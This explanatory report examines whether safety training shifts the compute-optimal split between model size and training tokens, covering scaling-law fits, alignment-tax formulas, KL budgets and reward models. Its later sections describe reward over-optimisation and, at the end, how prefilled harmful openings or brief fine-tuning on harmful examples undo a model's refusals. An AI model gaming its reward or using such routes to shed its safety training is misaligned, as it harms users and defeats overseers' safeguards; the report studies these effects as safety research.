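# Does Safety Training Change the Compute-Optimal Way to Train a Language Model, and How Much Compute Does It Add?

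## Compute-optimal training and where safety training enters

Compute-optimal training means dividing a fixed budget of computation between the size of a language model and the amount of text it trains on, so that the model predicts text as well as that budget allows. The best-known studies of this division used base models, which have had no safety training. Safety training comes later and teaches a model to follow instructions and decline harmful requests. It may change the best division or only add to the compute required, and no published experiment appears to have measured which. The evidence below on how to divide a budget comes from base models, so it applies only indirectly to the safety-trained models that people use.

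### Parameters, tokens and compute

A language model takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or piece of a word. Its parameters are the adjustable numbers that determine those probabilities, and model size is usually measured by the number of parameters, N. In pretraining, the first stage, the developer runs a large body of text through the model and repeatedly adjusts the parameters to raise the probability of the tokens that actually came next. D is the number of tokens in that text.

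The score is the loss, the average negative natural logarithm of the probability the model assigns to the true next token. If the model gives the true token a probability of one in ten, the loss on that token is about 2.3. Some loss always remains because no model can predict text perfectly. The part that more parameters or training tokens can remove is called the reducible loss.

Training compute, C, is a count of floating-point operations (FLOPs), the individual additions and multiplications of the training run. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, gave the standard estimate. Processing one token takes about one multiplication and one addition per parameter, or 2N operations. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about twice as much again. That makes 6N per token, and over the whole run

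C ≈ 6ND.

The estimate leaves out a term that grows with the length of text the model processes at once. This term is small for large models on short texts. The estimate also assumes a dense model, which uses every parameter for every token.

At six FLOPs per parameter per token, training a 70-billion-parameter model on 1.4 trillion tokens (20 per parameter) takes 5.88 × 10²³ FLOPs. The same compute could train a 35-billion-parameter model on 2.8 trillion tokens (80 per parameter) or a 140-billion-parameter model on 0.7 trillion tokens (5 per parameter).

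### The isoFLOP sweep

Researchers find the split with the lowest loss by running an isoFLOP sweep, a set of training runs that use the same compute C but different model sizes N. Each run trains on D = C/(6N) tokens. The final losses form a U-shaped curve when plotted against model size, because the smallest models are too small to capture much of the structure in the text and the largest have trained on too little of it. The lowest point on the curve is the compute-optimal split for that budget.

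Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, ran such sweeps at nine budgets between 6 × 10¹⁸ and 3 × 10²¹ FLOPs. They fitted a parabola to the losses at each budget, took its lowest point as the best model size, and fitted a power law through the nine minima to project the best size for larger budgets. Developers shrink the parameter updates over the course of a run according to a schedule. Hoffmann and colleagues matched this schedule to the length of each run, because a run that stops partway through a longer schedule ends with a higher loss. Their largest sweep budget was about 1/200 of the 5.88 × 10²³ FLOPs in the example above, so any advice for large models relies on extrapolation.

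### Kaplan and Chinchilla

Kaplan and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, published the first influential estimate, in which the best N grows as C to the power 0.73 and the best D as C to the power 0.27. With ten times the compute, a developer following them would make the model about 5.4 times larger but use only 1.9 times as much training text. Large models of the next two years were similarly large relative to their training text. OpenAI's GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and DeepMind's Gopher 280 billion, each with about 300 billion training tokens, which is fewer than two tokens per parameter.

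Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 models and estimated the exponent for N in three ways, getting 0.50, 0.49 and 0.46. These estimates imply that parameters and tokens should grow in nearly equal proportion. The rule of thumb became 20 tokens per parameter. To test these estimates, they trained Chinchilla, the 70-billion-parameter model in the example, with the same compute as Gopher. Chinchilla scored 67.6% on MMLU, an exam-style benchmark covering 57 subjects, against Gopher's 60.0%, and did better on nearly all the other tasks. However, this test compared only two large runs, and the researchers' estimates of the best size for that compute budget ranged from 40 to 70 billion parameters.

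To find out why the Kaplan and Hoffmann results differed, Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, reproduced the Kaplan result and then removed the suspected causes one at a time. On one web-text dataset, the exponent for N started at 0.84. It fell to 0.71 when they counted the compute of the model's final layer, and to 0.60 when they shortened the warm-up at the start of training, which had been too long for small models. Hoffmann and colleagues had suspected that the cause was a schedule that didn't match the length of each run, but correcting this lowered the exponent only to 0.57. Tuning the optimizer separately for each model size brought it to 0.50, even with no decay in the schedule. Most of the apparent disagreement about how language models scale therefore came from differences in counting compute and tuning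 the training runs, and anyone who reports that safety training changes the exponent will have to rule out the same causes.

The figure of 20 has held up reasonably well. Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (*Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, 2025) noticed that the parameter counts in the Chinchilla study were ambiguous by up to 15.2%. They refitted the law under three interpretations and got an optimum near 20 each time.

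### Training past the optimum

Few developers now stop at 20 tokens per parameter. That rule minimises loss for a given training budget but ignores the compute needed to run the model afterwards, which is about 2N operations per token for a model with N parameters. *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal* (Sardana, Portes and colleagues, 2024) includes this compute in the calculation. In its example, a developer wants the quality of a compute-optimal 13-billion-parameter model and expects users to put two trillion tokens through it. Training a 7-billion-parameter model for longer, to the same quality, saves 17% of the total compute. *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (2026) gives another reason to train a smaller model for longer, which is that each attempt takes less compute when users draw many answers and keep the best.

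Developers have moved a long way in this direction. *Latent Feedback Is a Compute and Data Amplifier* (Huang, Dwivedi and colleagues, 2026) collected 257 base models whose developers had published both N and D.

| Type and size of model | Median tokens per parameter |
|---|---|
| Dense, under 1 billion | 6,800 |
| Dense, 1 to 10 billion | 1,040 |
| Dense, 10 to 100 billion | 210 |
| Mixture-of-experts | 1,640 per active parameter |

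A mixture-of-experts model uses only some of its parameters, the active ones, to process each token. The smaller models have higher ratios of training tokens to parameters partly because developers often train a whole family on the same text. Meta trained each Llama 2 model on two trillion tokens, which is 29 per parameter for the 70-billion-parameter version and 286 for the 7-billion one, according to Epoch AI's *training tokens per parameter*, a table of published models.

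If safety training moved the optimum from 20 to 25 tokens per parameter, a developer who trains at 1,000 to reduce the compute needed to run the model would have little reason to change plans. The fitted scaling laws are also less reliable at such high ratios. Sardana and colleagues saw loss still falling at 10,000 tokens per parameter in their smallest model, but found that laws fitted only to runs below about 100 overestimate the benefit of extra tokens.

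### After pretraining

A base model continues text, so when asked for instructions to make a poison, it may supply them, refuse, or add more questions, depending on what tends to follow such a request in its training text. Splitting the compute budget better between model size and training data does not ensure a safe response. Hoffmann and colleagues scored 25,000 unprompted samples from Chinchilla with an automatic toxicity classifier. The mean score was 0.087, against 0.081 for Gopher, a negligible difference even though the two models used equal compute with very different ratios of training tokens to parameters. Two models are thin evidence, but they suggest that safe behaviour needs its own training.

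Developers usually do safety training in stages, which also teach the model to be useful. For example, DeepSeek pretrained its V3 model on 14.8 trillion tokens, then used supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning.

In supervised fine-tuning, the model trains on example conversations with good replies, using the same next-token loss as in pretraining. Each step raises the probability of the demonstrated reply and, because probabilities sum to one, lowers the total probability of other replies. If the examples include refusals of dangerous requests, the model becomes more likely to refuse similar requests.

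Preference training uses pairs of replies to the same prompt, with a judgement of which is better. Some methods first train a separate reward model to predict these judgements. Others, such as direct preference optimisation, train the language model directly to raise the probability of the preferred reply relative to the rejected one. That method's objective depends only on the gap between the two, so the preferred reply can become less likely than it was before training, as long as the rejected one's probability falls further.

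In reinforcement learning, the model generates its own replies, and a reward model, a set of rules or an automatic check scores them. Training then makes high-scoring replies more probable and low-scoring ones less so. Developers often add a penalty on KL divergence, a measure of how far the new output probabilities are from the old ones. With a penalty of strength β, training would ideally make each reply's new probability proportional to its old probability times exp(r/β), where r is the reply's reward. Suppose a model complies with a harmful request 60% of the time and otherwise refuses, and refusals get a reward 4β higher than compliance. Ideal training would then cut the odds of compliance by a factor of e⁴, about 55, and the model would comply about 2.7% of the time.

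All three stages, by design, move probability away from what the pretraining text would predict. In their sweeps, Kaplan, Hoffmann and their colleagues measured the loss of models that had not gone through any of these stages.

### Three readings of the hypothesis

The hypothesis is that restricting what a model may output changes the amount or kind of training it needs. A "shift" in the scaling law can mean at least three different things, and evidence for one need not support the others.

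Safety training could increase the compute needed to reach a given capability without changing the best ratio of tokens to parameters. If a safety-trained model always needed 10% more compute to match an unrestricted one, parameters and tokens would each grow by about 5%, and the best ratio would stay at 20 tokens per parameter. The extra compute could go into the safety phases or into more pretraining to recover capability lost in those phases. This loss is called the "alignment tax", and it is negative if capability rises. Researchers already use compute multipliers to measure improvements in training. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) reports a multiplier of 2.1 from choosing pretraining documents by their similarity to benchmark questions, meaning that the baseline needed 2.1 times the compute for equal performance. A multiplier could also express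 the extra compute for safety training, as the multiple of the unrestricted model's compute that the safety-trained model needs to match it.

On the ratio reading, the question is whether safety training moves the lowest point of the isoFLOP curve. If the best ratio at Chinchilla's budget rose from 20 to 40 tokens per parameter, the best model would have about 49 billion parameters and train on about 2 trillion tokens. The lowest point can move only if the harm done by safety training depends on how the developer divides compute between model size and training tokens. Larger models would be favoured if small models lost the most capability, and shorter runs would be favoured if the loss grew with the length of pretraining. If every model on the curve lost the same amount, the whole curve would rise and its lowest point would stay at the same model size.

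On the rate reading, safety training changes how fast capability improves as compute grows. Reducible loss falls roughly as a power of compute. Suppose safety training made the exponent 10% smaller, and restricted and unrestricted models started out equal. After a tenfold increase in compute, the restricted model would match an unrestricted model given about an eightfold increase. After a thousandfold increase, it would match one given about a five-hundredfold increase, in effect losing about half its compute. A test on small models could easily miss this effect because the gap grows with compute.

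Multipliers that vary with scale do occur in work unrelated to safety. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) treats the gain from replacing Kaplan's split with Chinchilla's as a function of the compute budget, and the study of document selection found that larger models do best with looser filtering. The exponent is also hard to estimate, even for base models. *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (Pearce and Song, 2024) compares Kaplan's value of 0.057 with 0.155 to 0.178 for Chinchilla. Kaplan's compute count left out the embedding layers, while Chinchilla's included them.

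Forecasters have a practical reason to distinguish these readings. To predict future capability from future spending on chips, they need a curve that connects the two, and a published scaling law gives them one fitted to unrestricted base models. Suppose that training budgets double every six months. If safety training added a constant 10% to the compute needed, it would delay a given capability by less than a month, which hardly matters next to the other uncertainties in such a forecast. If it moved the best ratio from 20 to 40 tokens per parameter, the same compute would call for about 40% more text, which matters if good text is scarce. If it made the exponent a tenth smaller, the delay would keep growing, and after five years safety-trained models would be about six months behind the forecast.

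## Which changes to the scaling law would move the best split

Each of the three readings corresponds to a change in the formula that relates a model's loss to its size and the amount of training text. Calculus gives the effect of each change on the best ratio of tokens to parameters. This theoretical argument takes constants that researchers fitted to base models and works out what would follow if safety training altered them. The resulting figures are this report's own calculations, not findings of the papers that supplied the constants. Experiments on fine-tuning, and on rounding a model's parameters to save memory, give some indirect evidence about which changes to expect.

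### The loss formula and its lowest point

Hoffmann and colleagues described the final loss of a pretraining run as a sum of three terms:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β.

E is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have. A/N^α is the extra loss from having only N parameters, however well the model is trained, and B/D^β is the extra loss from stopping after D tokens. The last two terms make up the reducible loss. A and B set their size, and α and β set how fast they shrink as N and D grow.

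At fixed compute, C = 6ND, a model that is 1% larger trains on about 1% less text. The parameter term falls by about α per cent of its value and the token term rises by about β per cent of its value. Enlarging the model pays as long as the fall is bigger than the rise, so the best split is the point where the two are equal:

αA/N^α = βB/D^β.

Putting D = C/(6N) into this condition and solving gives the best ratio:

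D/N = (βB/αA)^(2/(α+β)) × (C/6)^((α−β)/(α+β)).

The constants that Hoffmann and colleagues published for this formula imply about 70 tokens per parameter, which contradicts their own isoFLOP sweeps. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) traced the contradiction to a fitting program that stopped too early. They read 240 data points off a figure in the original paper, refitted the formula and got E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, B = 2085.43, α = 0.3478 and β = 0.3658.

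With these values and Chinchilla's 5.88 × 10²³ FLOPs, the best model has 73 billion parameters and trains on 1.34 trillion tokens, or 18.4 per parameter. Its predicted loss is 1.97. Only 0.157 of that is reducible, with 0.080 in the parameter term and 0.076 in the token term. Because α and β are nearly equal, the best ratio of tokens to parameters falls by only about 6% for each tenfold increase in compute. Most of the changes below multiply this ratio by some factor, which is simplest to apply to the usual figure of 20 tokens per parameter.

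The constants are uncertain. Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026), in *Ambiguous Fits*, found that fits of this formula that match the data equally well can give estimates of the compute needed to reach a given loss far beyond the data that differ by a factor of 14 or more. Most of the results below depend only on α and β, which have standard errors of about 0.02, and not on A and B, which are much less certain.

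### Changes that leave the split alone

A rise in E lifts the whole isoFLOP curve equally, so its lowest point stays at the same model size. Multiplying A and B by the same factor k also leaves the best split unchanged, because k cancels from both sides of the condition.

Neither change is free. Along the line of best splits, both reducible terms shrink as C to the power −αβ/(α+β), which is −0.178, so doubling the compute removes only about 12% of the reducible loss. Undoing a k-fold increase in reducible loss therefore takes k^5.6 times the compute, where 5.6 is 1/0.178:

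- 1% more reducible loss costs 6% more compute
- 5% more costs 31%
- 10% more costs 71%.

At Chinchilla's scale, 5% of the reducible loss is 0.008, or 0.4% of the total loss. A seemingly negligible difference in loss can therefore correspond to a large amount of compute. With Hoffmann and colleagues' original exponents, the power would be 6.5 and offsetting the 5% increase would take 37% more compute, so the conclusion doesn't depend on which fit is used.

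A rise in E, the irreducible loss, takes proportionally more compute to offset as models grow. If safety training added 0.01 to the loss of every model, a developer at Chinchilla's budget would need about 1.45 times the compute to get back to the old loss. At a hundred times that budget, the developer would need 2.4 times the compute, because the reducible loss has shrunk from 0.157 to 0.069 and 0.01 is a larger share of it. If E rose by more than 0.157, no amount of compute would bring a model back to Chinchilla's loss. A constant penalty can therefore be mistaken for a change in how fast loss falls with compute, even though α and β are the same as before.

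### Changes that move it

The split moves when safety training makes one reducible term larger relative to the other. If only A rises by 20%, parameters become more valuable, and the best ratio falls by a factor of 1.2^2.8, from 20 tokens per parameter to 12. If only B rises by 20%, the best ratio rises to 33.

| Change | Best tokens per parameter | Compute for the same loss, relative to no change |
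|---|---|---|
| E up by 0.01 | 20 | 1.45 (at Chinchilla's budget) |
| A and B both up 5% | 20 | 1.31 |
| A up 20% | 12 | 1.69 |
| B up 20% | 33 | 1.65 |
| A tenth of the parameters lost | 18 | 1.11 |

The compute figures assume that the developer has moved to the new best split. The large shifts in the third and fourth rows come with a steep drop in capability. A rise in A large enough to halve the best ratio would also double the compute needed to reach a given loss.

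The last row shows how A might rise alone. If a tenth of the parameters went into safe behaviour and contributed nothing to predicting text, the model would perform like one with 0.9N parameters, which is equivalent to raising A by 3.7%. *Scaling Laws for Precision* (Kumar, Ankner and colleagues, 2024) used this idea of an effective parameter count for models trained with fewer bits per number. Its fitted law implies that a developer who has to train at low precision should use more parameters and less text, because each parameter contributes less. It is unknown whether safety training uses up parameters in this sense.

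The best split also depends on whether safe behaviour takes up a fixed share of the parameters or a fixed number of them. Schaeffer and colleagues altered the parameter counts in the Chinchilla data and refitted the law to test how sensitive the results were to errors. When they multiplied every count by the same constant, A absorbed the change and the best ratio of tokens to parameters changed by the same factor at every budget. When they added the same number to every count, the fitted α ranged from 0.20 to 0.48 and the best ratio drifted with compute. If safe behaviour took up a fixed number of parameters, small models would lose the largest share of their capacity. The best ratio would then be below 20 at small budgets and rise back towards 20 as models grew.

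Changes in α and β correspond to the rate reading. If both exponents shrank by 10%, and both reducible terms were unchanged at some starting budget, the best split would not change at any budget. If only α shrank by 10%, the best ratio of tokens to parameters would fall by 16% with each tenfold increase in compute instead of 6%. At the starting budget, the ratio would be about a third higher than for unrestricted models, because a smaller α makes extra parameters less useful. It would drop below theirs only after compute had grown about 370-fold. Someone who ran sweeps only at small budgets would therefore get the direction of the shift wrong for large ones.

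Changing the training task or adding privacy constraints can shift the best split a lot. *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025) covers models that learn to restore masked-out text instead of predicting the next token. It reports exponents similar to those of ordinary models but calls for 2.2 to 6.7 times as much training text as Chinchilla's rule, with a correspondingly smaller model. That multiplies the ratio of tokens to parameters by between 5 and 45. With Chinchilla's exponents, B would have to grow relative to A by a factor of 1.8 to 3.9 to produce that shift. In *Scaling Laws for Differentially Private Language Models*, McKenna, Huang and colleagues (2025) found that adding noise during training to protect individuals' data typically makes the best model at least ten times smaller. Both changes affect every step of pretraining, whereas safety training usually comes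 afterwards and is much shorter, so neither result shows how far safety training would move the split.

The best split can also appear to move because the performance measure changed. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* fitted the same formula to individual benchmarks and found a slightly different best split for each. Comparing the optimum for base models on text loss with the optimum for safety-trained models on an exam will therefore probably show some difference, even if safety training did not cause it.

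### The cost of the safety phase

So far the whole budget has gone into pretraining. If the safety phase has to come out of the same budget, its cost can move the best split even when it does no harm to capability. Suppose the phase costs K·N^a·D^b, so that the total is

6ND + K·N^a·D^b.

The exponents a and b describe how the cost of the phase grows with model size and with the amount of pretraining text. Let s be the phase's compute divided by the compute of pretraining. Making the model 1% larger now adds (1 + as)% of the pretraining compute to the bill, and using 1% more text adds (1 + bs)%. At the best split, the last unit of compute reduces the loss equally whichever way the developer spends it, so the condition becomes

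(αA/N^α)(1 + bs) = (βB/D^β)(1 + as).

If a is larger than b, safety training raises the compute needed for extra parameters relative to extra text, so the best model is smaller. Supervised fine-tuning on a fixed set of conversations has a = 1 and b = 0, because each token takes about 6N operations and the number of tokens is the same for every model. Reinforcement learning also has a = 1 and b = 0 if the number and length of generated replies stay the same. In both cases, extra parameters add compute to pretraining and the safety phase, while extra pretraining text adds compute only to pretraining.

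For a phase of this kind, with the total budget held fixed, the best ratio rises from 20 tokens per parameter to about 21 when s is 2%, 26 when s is 10%, and 142 when s is 100% and the phase is as large as pretraining. Here s is the share after the developer has adjusted the split. The compute used to serve users has the same effect, as in the calculation by Sardana and colleagues, because it also has a = 1 and b = 0.

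The exponents a and b would differ for other phases. If a developer always used one token of safety training for every hundred tokens of pretraining, a and b would both be 1. The two brackets would cancel, and the phase would add 1% to the compute without changing the best ratio. Larger models may need fewer examples to learn the same rule, which would put a below 1. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (Canale, 2026) estimated an exponent of 0.60 for the compute that text classifiers needed to withstand a set of attacks. With a = 0.6, b = 0 and s = 10%, the best ratio would be about 24 instead of 26.

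If b were larger than a, the best model would be larger than before. That could happen if behaviors learned over a longer pretraining run were harder to change, but Canale's measurements don't separate the effect of pretraining text from that of model size.

### A tax that depends on size or text

The safety phase may also reduce capability, and this alignment tax can push the split in the opposite direction. Write the tax as an addition to the loss,

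τ = T·D^h/N^g,

where T is a constant, g describes how fast the tax shrinks as models get larger, and h how fast it grows with longer pretraining. At fixed pretraining compute, the condition for the best split becomes

αA/N^α + (g + h)τ = βB/D^β.

The new term gives the developer another reason to enlarge the model. At fixed compute, a larger model also trains on less text, so g and h both favor a larger model and affect the best split only through their sum.

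Suppose the tax equals 5% of the reducible loss at the old optimum, or about 0.008 at Chinchilla's scale. The best ratio of tokens to parameters falls from 20 to 14 if the tax either shrinks with the square root of N (g = 0.5, h = 0) or grows with the square root of D, and to 11 if it does both. If larger models lost more capability than small ones, g would be negative and the best model would be smaller.

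The tax and the compute used by the safety phase can shift the best ratio in opposite directions and cancel out. For example, a phase with a = 1 and b = 0 that uses 10% as much compute as pretraining would raise the best ratio from 20 to 26. A tax that equals 3.6% of the reducible loss and falls as 1/√N would bring it back to 20. So a sweep that shows no shift in the best ratio doesn't rule out a tax.

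Evidence for the shape of the tax is indirect at best. Canale proposes that the effort and loss of capability involved in reaching a safety target follow a power law in model size, but found no paper that had measured this directly. The clearest fitted example of the form above comes from Kumar and colleagues, who trained models of 30 to 220 million parameters on 1.5 to 26 billion tokens and then rounded the parameters to fewer bits. The added loss grew with the number of training tokens and shrank with model size, and the two exponents were similar, so it depended roughly on the ratio D/N. They suggest that longer training packs more information into the parameters, which makes any disturbance more harmful. Their runs covered about 7 to 870 tokens per parameter, a range that includes the Chinchilla optimum. However, safety training changes parameters in a direction chosen to improve behaviour,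 so it may not do the same damage as rounding.

Fine-tuning experiments bear more directly on the question. In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned checkpoints of OLMo-1B, an open model with about a billion parameters, on Anthropic-HH, a collection of human judgements about helpful and harmless replies. The version pretrained on 3 trillion tokens was up to 3% worse at following instructions than the version pretrained on 2.3 trillion, although it had been the better base model. Because the learning-rate schedule differs between checkpoints of a single run, they also pretrained small models of 15 to 90 million parameters separately for each budget. With fine-tuning settings held fixed, fine-tuning did more damage to models that had been pretrained for longer, as did random noise of a fixed size.

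These results support a positive h, but mostly at token-to-parameter ratios far above the compute-optimal one of about 20. The decline in OLMo-1B began after about 2,500 tokens per parameter, and the lowest ratio in the small-model experiments was about 44. Springer and colleagues saw no such decline in 7-billion-parameter models trained on up to 3 trillion tokens, or roughly 430 per parameter. A tax that becomes serious at 2,500 tokens per parameter may be too small at 20 to affect the split.

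The dependence on D also seems to come partly from how developers run pretraining. *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining* (2026) attributes it to sharpness, meaning how steeply the loss rises when the parameters move a little, and reports that shrinking the updates towards the end of pretraining increases sharpness. *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) reports that a training method designed to keep sharpness low reduced forgetting by 80% in one test on a 60-million-parameter model, and that the benefit grew with the number of pretraining tokens. Using such a method would reduce h and might move the best split back towards that of a base model.

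The findings on model size conflict. Canale's review cites experiments in which reinforcement learning from human feedback lowered the scores of models below about 10 billion parameters but raised those of models with 13 and 52 billion. That fits a positive g, with a negative tax at the larger sizes. But *CapTrack* (2026), which compares many capabilities before and after post-training, finds no consistent relation between size and forgetting, though smaller models forgot more in a few areas, most clearly in handling citations. *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain* (2026) reports severe forgetting at high learning rates and little or none at well-chosen ones, and a repeat on a 14-billion-parameter model gave the same result. The apparent value of g may therefore depend on whether researchers tuned the safety phase properly at every size.

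Researchers can estimate g by comparing models of different sizes trained on the same text, or h by comparing checkpoints of one model, but neither of these common designs measures the sum g + h. To find out how the tax affects the best split, they would have to run an isoFLOP sweep and apply the same safety requirement to every model.

### How flat the optimum is

Even a real shift may make little practical difference, because the isoFLOP curve is very flat near its lowest point. If a developer uses r times the best ratio, the extra compute needed to match the loss at the best split is approximately

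(α + β)/8 × (ln r)²,

as a fraction of the budget. The square means that small errors cost almost nothing. For larger errors the approximation drifts, so the following figures come from the full formula.

| Ratio used, relative to the best | Extra compute to match the best split |
|---|---|
| 1.3 times | 0.6% |
| 2 times | 4% |
| 4 times | 18% |
| 10 times | 58% |
| 50 times | 250% |

A ratio that is too low by the same factor carries about the same penalty. The last row roughly describes a developer who trains at 1,000 tokens per parameter. The fitted laws give overly optimistic predictions at ratios that high, so the true penalty is probably higher.

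An independent calculation gives similar results. Czech, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2*, refitted the isoFLOP data that Meta published for Llama 3 and compared two ways of estimating the best split at 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOPs. One method gave about 60% more tokens than the other. They estimated that using the higher token count would waste 6.5% of the budget, or about $1.4 million. At fixed compute, 60% more tokens means a proportionally smaller model, so the ratio of tokens to parameters is too high by a factor of 1.6², or about 2.6. Under the Chinchilla constants, an error of that size wastes 7.5%.

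A change in the level of the loss therefore matters much more to a developer than a change in the best split. In the example where safety training raises A by 20%, the developer needs 69% more compute to reach the old loss. Staying at 20 tokens per parameter when the best ratio has fallen to 12 adds only about 2% to that. If a safety phase uses 10% as much compute as pretraining, the best ratio rises from 20 to 26, but a developer who stays at 20 wastes less than 1% of the total compute.

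Because the loss curve is flat near its minimum, a shift in the best split is hard to detect. At 10²⁰ FLOPs, within the range of Hoffmann and colleagues' sweeps, missing the best ratio by 30% raises the predicted loss by only 0.0008, and missing it by a factor of two raises it by 0.006. The single best run in a sweep is therefore weak evidence of where the minimum is. Locating the minimum requires fitting a curve to models well to either side of it, trained and measured in the same way with and without the safety phase.

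## Defining the safety constraint and holding it fixed

An isoFLOP sweep of safety-trained models is a fair comparison only if the models are equally safe. If the small models refuse 99% of harmful requests and the large ones 90%, a gap in capability between them may reflect the gap in safety. "Safe outputs" therefore needs a definition that works for models of any size. The definition could limit how far the output probabilities may move from those of the base model, or it could set a maximum rate of harmful replies on a stated test. The experiments below concern reward models, refusals and forgetting, so they are only indirect evidence about the compute-optimal split. The formulas for the alignment tax are theoretical.

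### A limit on distance from the base model

For a model with distribution π over replies and a base model with distribution π₀, the KL divergence is

KL(π‖π₀) = Σ π(y) ln(π(y)/π₀(y)),

where the sum runs over every possible reply y to a prompt. The unit is the nat. The value is zero when the two distributions match, and it is large when the new model favours replies that the base model hardly ever gave. A KL budget is a cap on this quantity, averaged over prompts.

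The KL penalty used in reinforcement learning is a softer version of such a cap. With it, training maximises

average reward − β × KL(π‖π₀),

where β is the strength of the penalty and has nothing to do with the exponent β in the loss formula. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) gives the solution:

π*(y) = π₀(y) exp(r(y)/β)/Z.

This is the earlier rule for reweighting replies by their rewards, with Z as the constant that makes the probabilities sum to one. In terms of π*, the objective is β ln Z − β × KL(π‖π*). Only the second term depends on π, so the objective is highest when π equals π*. In the earlier example, a reward gap of 4β cut compliance with a harmful request from 60% to 2.7%, which moves the model about 0.78 nats from the base model on that prompt.

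The limiting case is an outright ban, where training removes some kind of reply and leaves the other replies in their old proportions. If the removed replies held a share p of the base model's probability, each remaining reply becomes 1/(1−p) times as likely, so the KL divergence is −ln(1−p). This is 0.92 nats if the removed replies held 60% of the probability. It is only about 0.01 nats if they held 1%, yet that 1% might include every reply in Welsh or every correct proof, so the model could lose a whole skill. In contrast, a model that learns to open every reply with a greeting the base model would use one time in a million has a KL divergence of 13.8 nats and need not lose any skill.

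A reported KL figure means little without its direction and the prompts used to measure it. KL(π₀‖π) averages over the base model's replies and becomes infinite if the trained model can no longer give a reply that the base model could, so it is much more sensitive to a lost skill than KL(π‖π₀).

Even so, distance sometimes predicts lost capability well. *RL's Razor* (2025) compared supervised fine-tuning with reinforcement learning and found that the KL divergence from the base model, measured on the new task, predicted how much the model forgot of its earlier abilities. In a small test with images of handwritten digits, the results for both methods fell on a single curve. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, gives an R² of 0.96 for the relationship, so KL accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) found a correlation of only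 0.52 across its models, methods and datasets, which corresponds to about 27% of the variation, and a larger KL did not always go with more forgetting. It also notes that the evidence in *RL's Razor* came mostly from synthetic tasks. KL is therefore a useful warning sign, but a sweep still has to measure capability separately.

### True reward against KL

A KL budget doesn't hold the quality of the behaviour constant either. Training maximises the score from a reward model, which only approximates what people want, and pushing that score too high can make the replies worse. Researchers call this reward over-optimisation.

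Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the effect. Human judgements would have cost too much, so a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters stood in for the human judges. The researchers used it to label 100,000 pairs of replies and trained smaller reward models, of 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels. Then they optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter language model against each of the smaller reward models, either by reinforcement learning or by best-of-n, which means drawing n replies and keeping the one with the highest score. Writing x for the square root of the KL divergence, they found that the gold score followed

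- x(c₁ − c₂x) for best-of-n
- x(c₁ − c₂ ln x) for reinforcement learning.

The constants c₁ and c₂ depend on the method and the reward model. Both curves rise to a peak and then fall. The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, or about 6 nats, and it then predicted the results up to n = 60,000, or about 10 nats.

Language models of 1.2 and 6 billion parameters reached their best gold scores at almost the same KL, which is encouraging for comparisons across model sizes, though this covers only two sizes. However, reinforcement learning used far more KL than best-of-n for a similar improvement, so a given KL budget does not represent the same amount of optimisation under different methods. The KL penalty had about the same effect on the gold score as stopping training early, although Gao and colleagues warned that this result might depend on their training settings.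 They also pointed out that a small, well-aimed change could alter behaviour substantially within a small budget, as in the 1% example.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) later found that the reinforcement-learning formula also fits methods that train directly on preferences without a reward model. It used win rates judged by GPT-4 instead of the gold score.

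Gao and colleagues had found no clean rule for the number of comparisons. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. With M comparisons and a budget of κ nats, the achievable gain grows roughly as

√min(ln M, κ).

In this model, M comparisons give information only about the replies they contain, and the gain from picking the best of about M randomly drawn replies grows only as the square root of ln M. Moving more than about ln M nats from the base model brings no further gain and risks over-optimisation. Ten times as many comparisons therefore justify moving only about 2.3 nats further. Going from 10,000 comparisons to 100,000 would raise the gain by about 12%.

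They tested the rule with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For the smallest reward model, the square-root form fitted with an R² of 0.992 and plain ln M with 0.990, so that test barely distinguishes them. The square-root form had a clearer advantage with the larger reward models when the labels had no noise. All the replies came from one 4-billion-parameter model, which the researchers did not train further, so whether the useful budget depends on the size of the language model remains open.

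### Safety in the first few tokens

The KL divergence of a whole reply is the sum of the divergences at each token, averaged over the replies that the new model gives. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) paired 330 harmful requests with harmful answers and compared the base and safety-trained versions of Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B at every token of each answer. The two versions differed most in the first few tokens and much less after that. The safety-trained models would rarely write these answers themselves, so although the measurements show where safety training works against a harmful answer, they do not show exactly how the KL of ordinary replies divides among tokens.

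A few opening tokens can be enough to produce a refusal because a base model already tends to continue a refusal once it has begun. The Llama-2-7B base model gave harmful replies to 68.6% of the requests. When Qi and colleagues began its reply with "I apologize, but I cannot", the rate fell to 2.1% without any further training. When they instead supplied the opening of a harmful answer to safety-trained models, the rate rose from almost zero to more than 50%. Six steps of fine-tuning on 100 harmful examples raised the rate for the safety-trained Llama from 1.5% to 87.9%, and the largest changes were again in the first tokens.

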